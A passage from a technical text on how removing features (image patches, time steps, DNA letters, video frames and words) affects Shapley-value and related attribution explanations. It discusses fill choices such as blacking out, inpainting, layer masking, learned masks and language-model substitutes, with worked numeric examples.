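The fill can also be evidence for a class. When Balasubramanian and Feizi blacked out the birds in photographs of prairie grouse, the network often predicted "black grouse". It classified blacked-out bee-eaters as kites or vultures. The outline of the removed region can also reveal the class, since a black hole in the shape of sunglasses, in the middle of a face, still looks like sunglasses. If the network recognises the sunglasses from the hole, an analyst could wrongly conclude that it relies on the face around them. Conversely, an analyst who sees the network predict "black grouse" could wrongly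 conclude that the grass around the bird gives it no information about the class.

Blurring part of an image adds fewer false clues than filling it with a fixed colour, but it also removes less information. Jain and colleagues blurred whole images with a Gaussian filter 21 pixels wide and could still roughly tell by eye what the images showed.

The shap package's image masker can fill a removed region with a fixed value or image, a blur of a chosen width, or the output of one of two inpainting algorithms from the OpenCV library, Telea and Navier–Stokes. Both algorithms spread colour and shading inwards from the region's edge. They need no training and can't draw a new object, so a large region ends up as a smooth smear. An analyst who wants a more realistic fill has to supply a masking function.

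### Spliced digits

Frye and colleagues tested marginal removal on handwritten digits whose pixels are either on or off, using a network that classified 98% of the test digits correctly. Each spliced image given to the network mixes fragments of two digits.

Frye and colleagues plotted a pixel's average contribution against the size of the coalition it joins. Under marginal removal, almost all of the credit came from large coalitions, in which few pixels belonged to the other digit. With smaller coalitions, the network couldn't make a sensible prediction, and one more correct pixel made little difference. Under conditional removal, the network needed far fewer pixels to make a sensible prediction.

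This matters because the Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same total weight. Efficiency fixes the sum of the attributions, so if small coalitions contribute almost nothing, large ones determine nearly all of that sum. When a pixel joins a large coalition, most of its neighbours are already present. Marginal Shapley values for images therefore share part of the weakness of leave-one-out, which understates the importance of pixels that can substitute for each other.

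The resulting pictures also looked different. Marginal removal spread faint credit across the whole area of the digit, while conditional removal concentrated it on the pen strokes and some of the empty regions beside them. Empty regions can matter, since the gap at the top of a 4 distinguishes it from a 9, but a baseline of zero would give them no credit. Frye and colleagues judged these pictures by eye, and a clear picture isn't necessarily a correct explanation. As with the spliced outliers, some of the network's uncertainty is legitimate, because an image that is half 3 and half 7 has no correct label.

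### Missingness bias and its measure

Removing part of an image can change a classifier's prediction for two reasons: the classifier has less information, and whatever fills the gap affects its output. Missingness bias is the systematic part of the second effect. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that detects a tumour in a brain scan. It still detects the tumour when given only some of the relevant patches, but blacking out irrelevant patches while leaving the tumour visible changes its prediction to "healthy". Across many scans, the errors are skewed towards "healthy", even when the blacked-out patches avoid the centre of the image, where tumours are most likely to be.

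The usual measure compares how often the model predicts each class with and without masking. Let $p_c$ be the share of clean images that the model assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ the share of masked images. The missingness bias is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_c q_c \log\frac{q_c}{p_c}.$$

The divergence is zero when the shares are equal and grows as more of the masked predictions fall in classes that were rare among the clean predictions. If a model classifies half of the clean scans as healthy and 90% of the masked scans as healthy, the divergence is $0.9\log 1.8 + 0.1\log 0.2 \approx 0.37$. If it classifies all of the masked scans as healthy, the divergence is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.

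Sridhar and colleagues credit this measure to Jain and colleagues, who instead plotted the entropy of the predicted classes, $H(q) = -\sum_c q_c\log q_c$. The two measures are equivalent when the model predicts all $K$ classes equally often on clean images, because the KL divergence is then $\log K - H(q)$ and rises by as much as the entropy falls.

Errors in opposite directions cancel out in this measure. If masking changes as many predictions from healthy to tumour as from tumour to healthy, the share of each predicted class stays the same and the measure is zero, although many individual predictions are wrong.

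It can also indicate a bias where none exists. Suppose 60% of scans show a tumour and the mask hides the whole picture. The best guess is then always "tumour", so the share of tumour predictions rises from 60% to 100% and the divergence is about 0.51, entirely because of lost information. Comparing average predicted probabilities would avoid the problem, since an ideal model would give each fully hidden scan a 60% probability of a tumour. With light masking, the choice of measure matters less, and lost information does not easily explain a sudden preference for one unrelated class.

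### Mazes, crosswords and dropped patches

Jain and colleagues compared two kinds of network that need different removal rules. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 26 million parameters, they blacked out the missing patches. For ViT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million parameters, they left the missing patches out entirely. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens. Jain and colleagues deleted the tokens of missing patches after the positions had been encoded, so the remaining tokens kept their original positions.

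They trained both networks on ImageNet and tested them on 10,000 validation images. They removed patches in random order, most salient first, or least salient first, using a saliency map from a standard ResNet-50 as a rough guide to relevance.

Blacking out half of the patches at random shifted the ResNet's predictions towards a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The transformer still predicted the classes about equally often. In one example, the ResNet classified a masked flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. The transformer classified it as a flatworm twice and a sea slug once.

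The ResNet's predictions also changed quickly when the least salient patches were removed first, which suggests that the black squares affected it more than the loss of content did. To check whether the new predictions still made sense, Jain and colleagues measured how close they were to the original ones in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. With a quarter of the image masked, the ResNet's new predictions were largely unrelated to the picture, while the transformer's stayed close to its original ones.

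That figure is a particular problem for Shapley values because they give every coalition size the same total weight. About three quarters of the weight therefore falls on images with more than a quarter of their patches missing. For a ResNet given images with the missing patches blacked out, most of the average would come from predictions that have little to do with the original image.

Other fills didn't solve the problem. The dataset's mean colour, one random colour per image and a random colour for every pixel gave results close to those for black. Blur reduced the bias but left some of the removed information in the image. The bias was weaker with very large patches, and it remained when 50 superpixels per image were removed instead of squares. Jain and colleagues reached similar conclusions with other convolutional networks, including VGG-16 and InceptionV3.

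The main comparison changes both the network and the removal rule, so it doesn't show which one helped. Jain and colleagues also tested the transformer with blacked-out patches, and it was still much less biased than the ResNet, so much of the advantage comes from the transformer itself. Dropping the tokens instead reduced the bias further. Sridhar and colleagues also used a vision transformer, and their results with blacked-out brain scans show that it doesn't fully protect against this bias.

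To see how the bias affects explanations, Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight different fill colours and compared the highest-scoring patches for each of the 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet, explanations of the same prediction agreed barely more than random ones. The transformer's explanations with dropped tokens agreed perfectly, but dropping tokens involves no fill colour, so this agreement is not evidence of quality. The researchers also removed the top patches to see how fast the prediction changed. The ResNet's own explanations did about as well as random ones, while the transformer's clearly beat them. These experiments used LIME, not Shapley values, but both methods run the network on randomly masked images.

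In a practical test, Jain and colleagues removed the people from 21,634 photographs in the MS-COCO dataset and checked whether the networks' lists of other objects changed. The transformer's lists changed less than the ResNet's.

Dropping tokens can only remove whole patches, so to remove a superpixel with an irregular outline, Jain and colleagues dropped every patch it touched, which also removed some of its surroundings. Balasubramanian and Feizi write that dropping tokens makes a transformer completely insensitive to the mask's colour and shape. This is right about colour but seems too strong about shape. The remaining tokens carry their positions, so the outline of the gap is still in the input, although training only on complete pictures does little to teach a network to use it. Dropping tokens also differs from conditional removal, because the network's output for the remaining patches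 needn't equal its average output over all plausible completions.

### Layer masking for convolutional networks

Balasubramanian and Feizi designed layer masking to make a convolutional network ignore a region of an image without retraining. Painting over the region changes only the first layer's input, so the network still processes the painted pixels, and their effects spread through the later layers. Layer masking instead carries a map of visible and hidden positions through the network and applies it at every layer.

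The difficulty is at the edge of the hole, where a filter $k$ pixels wide can cover both visible and hidden pixels. If the method discarded the outputs at these positions, the visible region would shrink at every layer until nothing was left. If it kept them and set the hidden pixels to zero, filters that respond to edges would react to the sudden jump in pixel values.

Layer masking therefore keeps the mixed results but smooths the jump first. For each layer, it

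1. sets the hidden positions to zero,
2. fills the hidden positions next to the edge with the average of their visible neighbours, and repeats this until the filled border is at least $k$ wide,
3. applies the layer as usual, and
4. marks an output position as visible if the filter covered at least one visible input there.

In one of its last layers, a network such as ResNet-50 averages its activations over all positions. Layer masking divides this average by the fraction of positions that are visible, so that removing a large part of the image doesn't by itself lower the average.

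A ResNet-50 stayed above 70% accuracy with half of the 16 × 16 patches removed at random. Balasubramanian and Feizi also plotted accuracy against the share of the picture removed and measured the area under the curve. An area of 1 would mean the network was always right, however much of the picture was missing.

| Removal in random order | 16 × 16 patches | SLIC superpixels | Quickshift segments |
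|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.347 | 0.395 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.418 | 0.463 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.542 | 0.551 |

The gain is largest for square patches, where black squares look most like a maze. With black patches, removing the most salient ones first did less harm than removing patches at random (0.340 against 0.181). The salient patches lie next to each other and form one dark area, while random ones form a pattern like a crossword.

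High accuracy on masked images is desirable only while enough of the object remains visible. If the whole object is hidden, a correct answer may mean that the network used the outline of the mask. To test this, Balasubramanian and Feizi hid exactly the object in each photograph. They then cut the same mask into four quarters and moved each to the opposite corner, which hid the same area but destroyed the outline. Layer masking had lower accuracy than black or grey fills with the intact mask and higher accuracy with the rearranged one, as expected if it makes the network rely least on the outline. For sunglasses and obelisks, accuracy with black and grey fills was much closer between the two masks. Both objects have a distinctive shape, and their real colour is often close to the fill.

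On 512 images, LIME's scores also matched the outline of the labelled object better with layer masking than with black or grey. For square patches, the similarity was 0.250 with layer masking, 0.078 with grey and 0.020 with black, where 1 would be a perfect match. This comparison assumes that the network recognises an object from the object's own pixels. If a network used the background instead, even a correct explanation would get a low similarity.

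The advantage depends on how the network was trained. Many training recipes grey out parts of the pictures. A ResNet-50 trained that way handled grey patches well, though it was still influenced by the outline in some classes. For such a network, grey was the best fill for pictures of crates and pizzas with the mask rearranged. Vision transformers were still more robust than a ResNet with layer masking.

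### Filling the gap with a generative model

A generative inpainter is a neural network trained to fill in missing parts of images. It generates plausible content for the removed region based on the visible region, so the classifier receives what looks like an ordinary photograph. This is conditional removal, with the inpainter supplying the samples.

*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2019) uses such fills to search for the regions whose replacement most changes the classifier's decision. It reports more compact explanations with fewer artefacts than blurring the region or filling it with noise. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) adds an inpainter to three existing attribution methods, including LIME. All three located objects more accurately and became less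 sensitive to their settings. Neither paper computes Shapley values, but the same fills can define $v(S)$.

A good inpainter may put the removed object back. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of a dog's snout. If the rest of the dog is visible, the most likely completion is another snout. The classifier's output then hardly changes, and the snout seems unimportant even if the classifier relies on it.

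Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.9 to a dog with a snout and 0.3 to the same dog without one. If an inpainter redraws the snout in 80% of its samples, the average score is $0.8 \cdot 0.9 + 0.2 \cdot 0.3 = 0.78$, so the snout's leave-one-out attribution is 0.12. If another inpainter redraws it in only 10% of its samples, the average falls to 0.36 and the attribution rises to 0.54. The classifier and the photograph are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the inpainter's prior, which it learned from its own training images.

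Redrawing the removed snout can be correct, because conditional removal is meant to measure the information a region adds to the rest of the image, and nearly every dog has a snout. The snout still gets some credit under Shapley values, because they also add it to coalitions in which most of the dog is missing and the context doesn't imply a snout.

When a coalition has only a few visible patches, the inpainter has to generate nearly the whole scene, so the result depends mostly on the inpainter's prior. The amount of computation also grows quickly. Sampling 100 random orders of 196 patches takes about 19,500 filled images for one explanation, even with a single fill per coalition.

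### Swapping the inpainter

If an explanation depends on the inpainter's prior, it should change when a different inpainter fills the holes. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026) ran a check of this kind in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*. They studied vision-language models, which take a picture and a text prompt and answer in text. They removed one object at a time from each of 307 scenes with Nano Banana 2, a diffusion-based image editor. A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Human annotators checked that the objects were gone from the resulting 1,306 images.

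Each of nineteen models then wrote five one-sentence descriptions of every image. Wen and colleagues converted the descriptions into vectors that represent their meaning, and scored each object by how much the vectors changed when it was removed. They compared these scores with scores from 16,603 descriptions by 227 people, none of whom saw two versions of the same scene. Two groups of people agreed on the most important object in 73% of scenes, while the models agreed with people in 57% to 65%. The models also gave large objects more importance than people did.

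To test whether the inpainter had caused this gap, Wen and colleagues removed the same objects again with MAT, an older kind of inpainter. MAT is a generative adversarial network, trained to fool a second network that distinguishes real images from generated ones. It leaves more visible traces, but its prior is very different. The gap between models and people remained, and so did the models' preference for large objects.

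This is good evidence that the overall finding doesn't depend on one inpainter, but it is weaker evidence about individual attributions. Wen and colleagues compare averages over all scenes, and two inpainters could produce the same averages even if the most important object in a particular picture depended on which one was used. They also mention no new human descriptions of the MAT images. If they reused the old ones, part of the second gap could arise because people and models were shown different pictures. They also removed only one object at a time, so the inpainter always had most of the scene to work from. In a Shapley calculation, it would have much less to work from when the coalition is small.

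An image editor can also change pixels that should stay. When Nano Banana 2 removed a television, it also removed the pink glow of the television's LED light from the wall. That makes sense if the feature is the television as an object, because the light came from it. But if the features are patches, the glow belongs to patches that are still present, so the edited image no longer shows the coalition the analyst wanted to test. Wen and colleagues measured such changes outside the mask and found that they correlated only weakly with the size of the removed object ($r = -0.166$) and affected people and all but one of the models similarly.

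After the editor removed a fishing rod from one scene, people described a pile of trash instead of fishing equipment. Many of the vision-language models, however, inferred the missing context from what was left, and some described a removed object as though it were still there.

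## Removing time steps and events from a sequence

A sequence can be a series of sensor readings, a log of bank transactions, the frames of a video or a strand of DNA. Its features come in an order that carries information. The analyst can therefore delete a step and close the gap, which isn't possible with a column of a table or a patch of a photograph.

Deleting a step from a sequence shifts every later step. If an analyst deletes Wednesday from a series of daily sales, Thursday's figure moves into Wednesday's place, and a model that has learned a weekly pattern receives the rest of the series a day early. The change in its output then reflects both the missing value and the shift. Cells read a gene three letters at a time, so deleting one letter can turn ATG GCA TTC into ATG CAT TC, which changes every later group. Deletion works better for event logs, because an account with one fewer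 login is still an ordinary account, although the analyst has to recompute columns such as the time since the previous event.

Most methods fill the gap left by a removed time step rather than shorten the sequence. Adjacent steps are usually strongly correlated, so most of the removed step's information can be recovered from its neighbours. Filling the gap with a constant also creates a jump at each end and a flat stretch between them, and a model may treat either as a signal.

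### A false alarm from a fill

Suppose a detector returns 1 if the largest change between adjacent steps exceeds 2, and 0 otherwise. For the series 5, 5, 5, 5 it returns 0. Filling the third step with 0 gives 5, 5, 0, 5, so the detector returns 1 and the third step's leave-one-out score is $0 - 1 = -1$. This score would mislead an analyst into thinking the reading was preventing an alarm, when it only describes what would happen if the sensor dropped to zero for one step. Linear interpolation fills the gap with 5, so the detector still returns 0 and the score is 0. The analyst would then correctly conclude that the reading makes no difference given its neighbours.

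Computing Shapley values does not correct for badly chosen fill values. The table also includes the series 5, 5, 5, 9, which has a real jump. Interpolation here fills missing values at the ends of the series with the nearest present value, and the empty coalition, in which every time step is removed, is represented by a constant series.

| Series | Fill | Leave-one-out, third step | Shapley values |
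|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | zero | −1 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | interpolation | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| 5, 5, 5, 9 | zero | 0 | (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) |
| 5, 5, 5, 9 | interpolation | 1 | (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2) |

Replacing absent steps in the second series with zeros makes the detector fire for every coalition except the empty one, because either a present step lies next to an absent one or the real jump remains. All four steps therefore get equal credit. With interpolated values instead, the detector fires only if the steps on both sides of the jump are present. If the third step is missing, for example, the line from 5 to 9 climbs by at most 2 per step, which is too little to trigger the detector.

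Interpolation suits this detector but would mislead an analyst studying a model that looks for stretches without noise. *ShapeX* (2025) uses this kind of fill to compute Shapley values for segments that match characteristic patterns called shapelets. It fills a removed segment using the values at the segment's boundaries. Zeros are still common. According to *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025), some explanation frameworks use an all-zero series as their default background. *MotionBench-XAI* (2026), a benchmark of Shapley explanations for models of movement, warns that zeros, training averages and values copied from other recordings can produce anatomically impossible motion in skeleton data. It compares these fills with copies from the most similar recordings and with two generative models.

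### TimeSHAP and event logs

A recurrent network processes a sequence one event at a time and carries a summary of the past, called the hidden state, from each event to the next. Applying Kernel SHAP to the latest event alone leaves the hidden state unchanged, so earlier events get no credit. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) extends Kernel SHAP to the whole sequence, represented as a grid with a row for each attribute, such as the amount or the location, and a column for each event. A feature can be a whole row, a whole column or a group of cells.

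TimeSHAP's background is a grid the same size as the input, in which every event has the average value of each attribute in the training data. Removing an event overwrites its column with these averages, and removing an attribute overwrites its row. The rest is ordinary Kernel SHAP with baseline removal, so TimeSHAP estimates Shapley values.

Long logs have too many coalitions, so TimeSHAP first groups the distant events:

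1. It splits the sequence into an older part and a newer part, which at first contains only the latest event.
2. It treats the two parts as two features and computes their exact Shapley values, which takes four coalitions.
3. It moves the split back by one event at a time until the older part's attribution is smaller than a chosen tolerance.
4. It treats everything before the split as a single feature.

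To explain cells, TimeSHAP selects the events and attributes whose attributions exceed a second threshold. It scores each cell where a selected event and a selected attribute meet individually, and combines the remaining cells into a few groups. In one example with 60 events and 10 attributes, two events and three attributes pass the threshold, which reduces the number of features from 600 to 13.

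Bento and colleagues tested the method on a network that detects stolen bank accounts, with about 20 million logged events. For 1,000 flagged sequences and a tolerance of 0.025, grouping reduced the median number of features from 138.5 to 14. The share of sequences short enough for an exact calculation with 32,000 coalitions rose from 10% to 58%. Over ten runs, the standard deviation of the attributions fell from 1.71 to 0.98 times their mean, which is still very noisy. Grouping can also hide individual effects, because two old events with attributions of 0.2 and −0.2 cancel out in the total for the older part.

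On average, the latest event accounted for 41% of the score. In one log of 286 events, the latest event got an attribution of only 0.001, while a change of account settings four events earlier got 0.48. A login and a transaction followed that change, a sequence that fraud analysts recognise as typical of a stolen account. The client's age also got a high attribution, and a later audit found more false alarms for older clients.

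These findings agree with what the analysts knew, but the average event is an odd replacement for a removed one. About 70% of the logged events are logins, 20% are transactions and 10% are changes to the account. If three columns of zeros and ones record the type, the average event is 0.7 of a login, 0.2 of a transaction and 0.1 of an account change. Removing one event from a 75-year-old client's log also makes the client's recorded age drop to the average and then return to 75. Two attributes got zero attribution in every sequence. Bento and colleagues found that both were constant throughout the data, so replacing them with their averages changed nothing.

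### FIT and the learned generator

Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, introduced Feature Importance in Time (FIT), which fills gaps with samples from a learned model of the data. It asks how much each new measurement explains a change in the prediction since the previous time step. Let $p_t$ be the model's predicted distribution of the outcome from all measurements up to time $t$, and $p_{t-1}$ its prediction one step earlier. Let $p_S$ be the prediction from the full past plus only the measurements in $S$ at time $t$. The score of $S$ is

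$$I(S, t) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, p_S).$$

The first term measures the whole change in the prediction, and the second measures how much of that change $S$ leaves unexplained. To estimate $p_S$, Tonekaboni and colleagues train a recurrent generator to predict the next measurements from the past. They draw values for the measurements outside $S$ conditional on those in $S$, run the model on each draw and average the predictions. The method therefore uses conditional removal, but only at the latest time step.

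FIT doesn't compute Shapley values, because it scores only what $S$ adds when it is added first and doesn't average over other orders. Suppose a patient's predicted risk of death rises from 10% to 50%, and either the heart rate or the blood pressure alone explains the whole rise. The change, measured as a KL divergence, is $0.5\log 5 + 0.5\log(5/9) \approx 0.51$. Each measurement gets this full score, so the scores add up to twice the change.

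In the main simulation, three series depend on a hidden state that determines which of them controls the outcome. Tonekaboni and colleagues counted a measurement as important only if it belonged to the controlling series at a moment when the state changed. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks an important measurement above an unimportant one, so guessing scores 0.5. FIT scored 0.80, the next best method 0.57, and Gradient-SHAP, a gradient-based approximation of Shapley values, 0.49. This definition of importance favours FIT because FIT is built to detect changes. In an easier task, where a spike in one series determines the outcome, replacing measurements with random draws from the same series had a higher precision-recall score than FIT (0.93 against 0.87).

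The results on hospital data were also mixed. Tonekaboni and colleagues used records from the MIMIC-III database of intensive-care patients, removed the 50 measurements that each method ranked highest for a patient, and recorded how much worse the model's predictions became. Removing FIT's choices worsened predictions the most for a model of mortality, while removing Gradient-SHAP's did so for a model of treatments such as ventilation. The researchers couldn't delete a measurement, so they carried the previous one forward, which leaves the model with much of the same information when readings change slowly.

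A conditional generator can also fill in the removed parts of a sequence when computing Shapley values. *GRAIL* (2026) does this for time series and divides the credit with a two-level Owen value, among features and among the time regions within each feature.

### Learned masks and learned fills

*Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) reports that masking methods now dominate the explanation of time series, and that learned masks have been more successful than adaptations of LIME and SHAP. These methods search for one set of readings that preserves the prediction, instead of averaging over coalitions. They don't produce Shapley values, but they still have to replace the readings they hide with something.

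Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, introduced Dynamask. It gives every reading $x$ of every series its own mask value $m$ between 0 and 1. One version replaces the reading with

$$m\,x + (1 - m)\,\mu,$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the same series over a window that is centred on the reading and reaches $W$ steps in each direction. An optimiser adjusts the mask so that the prediction changes as little as possible while only a chosen fraction of the readings stay visible. Dynamask therefore learns which readings to hide, but the fill is a fixed formula. Other versions use a blur, or an average over past values only.

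A moving average avoids the false alarm in the flat series, but its window includes the reading that the average replaces. In the series 5, 5, 20, 5, with $W = 1$, the fill for the third step is 10. A third of the spike remains, and the jump detector still fires.

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested Dynamask on a model that sums the squares of a few known readings from a grid of 50 series and 50 time steps. They measured precision and recall as the threshold for calling a reading important rose. When few series were relevant, Dynamask scored 0.99 for precision and 0.58 for recall, while sampled Shapley values scored 1.00 and 0.14. But with a baseline of zero, the Shapley value of a relevant reading $x$ is exactly $x^2$, and every other reading gets zero. Recall measured this way is higher when the relevant readings get equal scores. The square of a typical normally distributed reading is about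 a seventh of the largest square among a hundred or so, which is close to 0.14. Occlusion and integrated gradients also give $x^2$ here, and they too scored 0.14 for recall. The low recall probably reflects differences in the sizes of the relevant readings, not a failure to find them.

In *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that zeros and averages can change the shape of a series, while blurs can leave the original signal in place. Their method, ContraLSP, learns the replacement values together with the mask. A recurrent network produces a replacement series for each input. Training pulls this series towards the replacements for a dissimilar group of inputs and away from those for similar inputs, so that it doesn't support the original prediction. The method also smooths the mask over time.

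On the ContraLSP paper's version of the hidden-state task, ContraLSP reached a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.81, while Dynamask reached 0.36 and 0.79. Crabbé and van der Schaar had reported 0.88 and 0.70 for Dynamask on a similar task, so such comparisons seem to depend heavily on the set-up. Removing the contrastive training lowered ContraLSP's scores only to 0.88 and 0.80, while removing the smoothing lowered its precision to 0.77. Most of the benefit in this task therefore came from the smoother mask rather than the new fill.

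Liu and colleagues also checked how far the filled series lie from the data by estimating the density of the original series and computing the average log-likelihood of the filled ones. A score closer to zero means a more typical series. In one simulation, filling with averages scored −30.8, filling with zeros −25.2 and ContraLSP −23.3. Extrmask, an earlier learned method, did better with −22.5, but Liu and colleagues note that nothing guarantees its fills are uninformative. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) uses similar distances and reports that its explanations stay closer to the original data than conventional masking does. A small distance isn't enough to show that a fill is good, because a method that put every removed value back would score perfectly and remove nothing.

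### Shuffled DNA

A DNA model usually receives each position as four numbers, one for each letter, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the others. Four zeros stand for no letter, which never occurs in a complete sequence. Random letters are valid inputs but have the wrong statistics. In human DNA, for example, G follows C much less often than the frequencies of the two letters imply, so a letter-by-letter shuffle creates too many CG pairs.

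Researchers therefore often use a background of shuffled copies that preserve the number of each pair of adjacent letters but can break up longer patterns. For example, ACAGATA contains the pairs AC, CA, AG, GA, AT and TA. ATACAGA contains the same six pairs but not the pattern GATA, to which some proteins bind. Another valid shuffle, AGATACA, still contains GATA, so analysts average over many shuffles.

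This background limits what the attributions can explain. A shuffled copy has the same share of Gs and Cs as the original, so if a model uses only that share, its output is the same for both and the attributions add up to zero. The method also breaks the requirement that the fill not depend on the absent features, since it builds the fill from their letters. And it preserves the pairs only in complete shuffles, because a coalition that mixes original letters with letters from a shuffled copy creates new pairs where the two meet. Using longer segments as features creates fewer of these joins.

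### Video frames and words in one game

In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) computed Shapley values for six vision-language models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. Each frame and each word of the question and answer options was a feature. They removed a frame by setting its pixels to zero and a word by replacing it with whitespace, so the positions of the other features stayed the same. The value of a coalition was the model's raw score for the letter of the correct answer. They used 50 or 60 questions from each of four datasets and 5,000 coalitions per explanation.

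To compare the video with the text, Pollard and Wray added up the absolute attributions in each part of the input. For LLaVA-Video with 64 frames on the EgoSchema dataset, the video accounted for 15% of the total, the question for 15% and the answer options for 70%. For VideoLLaMA3 with 180 frames, the shares were 30%, 14% and 56%. The average frame had a much smaller absolute attribution than the average word, and Pollard and Wray conclude that the models underuse the video.

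The comparison per feature doesn't support that conclusion well. Neighbouring frames are often near-copies, so Shapley values divide the credit among them, and sampling the same video more densely would make each frame's share smaller even if the model relied on the video just as much. The totals for the whole video are better evidence, but sampling errors don't cancel in a sum of absolute values. One random order of 180 frames takes about 180 coalitions, so 5,000 coalitions cover fewer than 28 orders, and fewer once the words are included. This noise could inflate the video's share in models that receive many frames, but it can't be the only influence, since LongVA received 128 frames and its video share was just 12%.

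Removing a whole part of the input at once avoids dividing the attribution among copies. When Pollard and Wray blacked out all frames, LLaVA-Video's accuracy on EgoSchema fell from 72% to 46%. When they blanked the question, it rose by 4 percentage points (two questions out of 50). The video and the question had equal shares of the attributions, but only the video was necessary for this accuracy. The test supports their other main claim, that a model can often choose among the answer options without reading the question. They also found that adding more wrong answers increased the contributions of the video and the question.

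## Removing words and passages from text

Removing one word from a sentence can reverse its meaning, which rarely happens when a patch is removed from a photograph or a reading from a time series. Words also have no natural average, so analysts can't fill a gap in a text with a mean or by interpolation. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding, but the average of two embeddings usually doesn't correspond to any word.

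### One word out of a negated sentence

Suppose a classifier labels the review "The film is not good" as negative, and we want to know how much "not" contributed. Each way of removing the word has a different side effect.

| Removal of "not" | Text given to the classifier | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The film is good | one word shorter, and the opposite claim |
| Mask token | The film is (mask) good | a symbol the classifier may not know from its training |
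| Padding token | The film is (padding) good | a symbol that normally only fills up the end of short texts |
| Random word | The film is Tuesday good | broken grammar |
| Substitutes from a language model | The film is very good; The film is not good | substitutes that carry opinions of their own |

Deleting "not" from "The film is not good" produces the opposite claim, whereas if the word were unknown, we couldn't tell whether the sentence had been negated. Suppose the classifier gives the original a 95% probability of being negative and "The film is good" only 2%. Deletion then gives "not" a leave-one-out score of 0.93. Now suppose a language model fills the gap instead, with "very" 70% of the time and "not" 30% of the time, and "The film is very good" also has a 2% probability of being negative. The average probability is $0.7 \cdot 0.02 + 0.3 \cdot 0.95 \approx 0.30$, so the score is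 0.65.

Shapley values don't avoid the problem. In half of all orders, "good" comes before "not", so "not" is added to a text that may already praise the film. Deletion is still reasonable if the analyst wants to compare the sentence with its positive version.

Deletion also shifts every later word to an earlier position. *COFT* (2026), a method for making a language model's reasoning fairer, compares the model's output with and without sensitive details. It replaces a detail of $k$ tokens with $k$ mask tokens, so the other tokens keep their positions. The number of mask tokens still reveals the length of the hidden text, which could help a model guess a name.

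Researchers disagree about whether mask tokens are neutral. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses them with large language models and states that they remove a word's meaning without creating off-distribution artefacts. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) left them out of their comparison because mask tokens don't appear when a classifier is trained on its task, so inputs containing them would "obviously" be off-distribution.

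### Averaging over a language model's substitutes

Kim and colleagues illustrate the problem with the review "It's also, clearly, great fun". Their classifier gives it a 97.9% probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers this to 89.0%, as if the comma were important evidence.

Their alternative, input marginalisation, averages the classifier's output over possible substitutes. Let $x_{-i}$ be the text without token $i$, and let $w$ range over the vocabulary. Then

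$$p(y \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{-i})\; p(y \mid x_{-i}, w).$$

The first factor is the probability that $w$ fills the gap, as estimated by BERT, a language model trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. The second factor is the output of the classifier under study with $w$ in the gap. Averaging over $w$ in this way is conditional removal of a single token. The attribution is the drop in log odds, $\log_2 \frac{p}{1-p}$, from the original text to this average, so the summary technique is leave-one-out.

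In the example, BERT gives "a" a probability of 0.9% and "not" 0.2%. Putting "not" in the gap lowers the classifier's output to 45.7%, but "not" is so unlikely that it hardly affects the average. If the other 98.9% went to substitutes that score the same as the comma, the average would be 97.8% and the comma's attribution would be about 0.07, compared with 2.5 when the padding token replaces the comma.

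The full sum takes one run of the classifier for each of the 30,522 tokens in BERT's vocabulary. Keeping only substitutes with a probability above 0.00001 reduced this to an average of 791 runs per input token, and the attributions correlated almost perfectly with those from the full sum.

On film reviews, words that annotators had tagged as neutral got an average attribution of 0.053 under input marginalisation and 0.175 under padding. Input marginalisation also captured how "bit" softens "disappointing", which padding did not. The attribution of "bit" depends on what else the reviewer could have written. Likely substitutes such as "very" would make the review harsher, so "bit" counts against the negative label.

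The results therefore depend on the language model. When Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews, the attribution of "film" in one example fell from 0.256 to 0.007, and that of "movie" in another fell from 0.631 to 0.321, although the classifier and the reviews were the same. The language model can also restore the removed word, just as an inpainter can redraw a dog's snout. In "The film is not good, it is terrible", the second half makes "not" easy to predict, so its leave-one-out score would be close to zero even if the classifier relies on it.

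The same substitutes can define $v(S)$ for Shapley values, but BERT has to fill many gaps at once. Kim and colleagues remove two tokens together by filling one gap and then the other given the first. With more gaps, the number of possible combinations of substitutes grows so fast that the analyst has to sample them. The quality of the substitutes also falls, because BERT was trained with only part of each text hidden. Kim and colleagues therefore stop their test after replacing 20% of the tokens. In a long text, about 80% of the Shapley weight falls on coalitions that leave out more than 20% of the tokens.

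### Five removal rules compared

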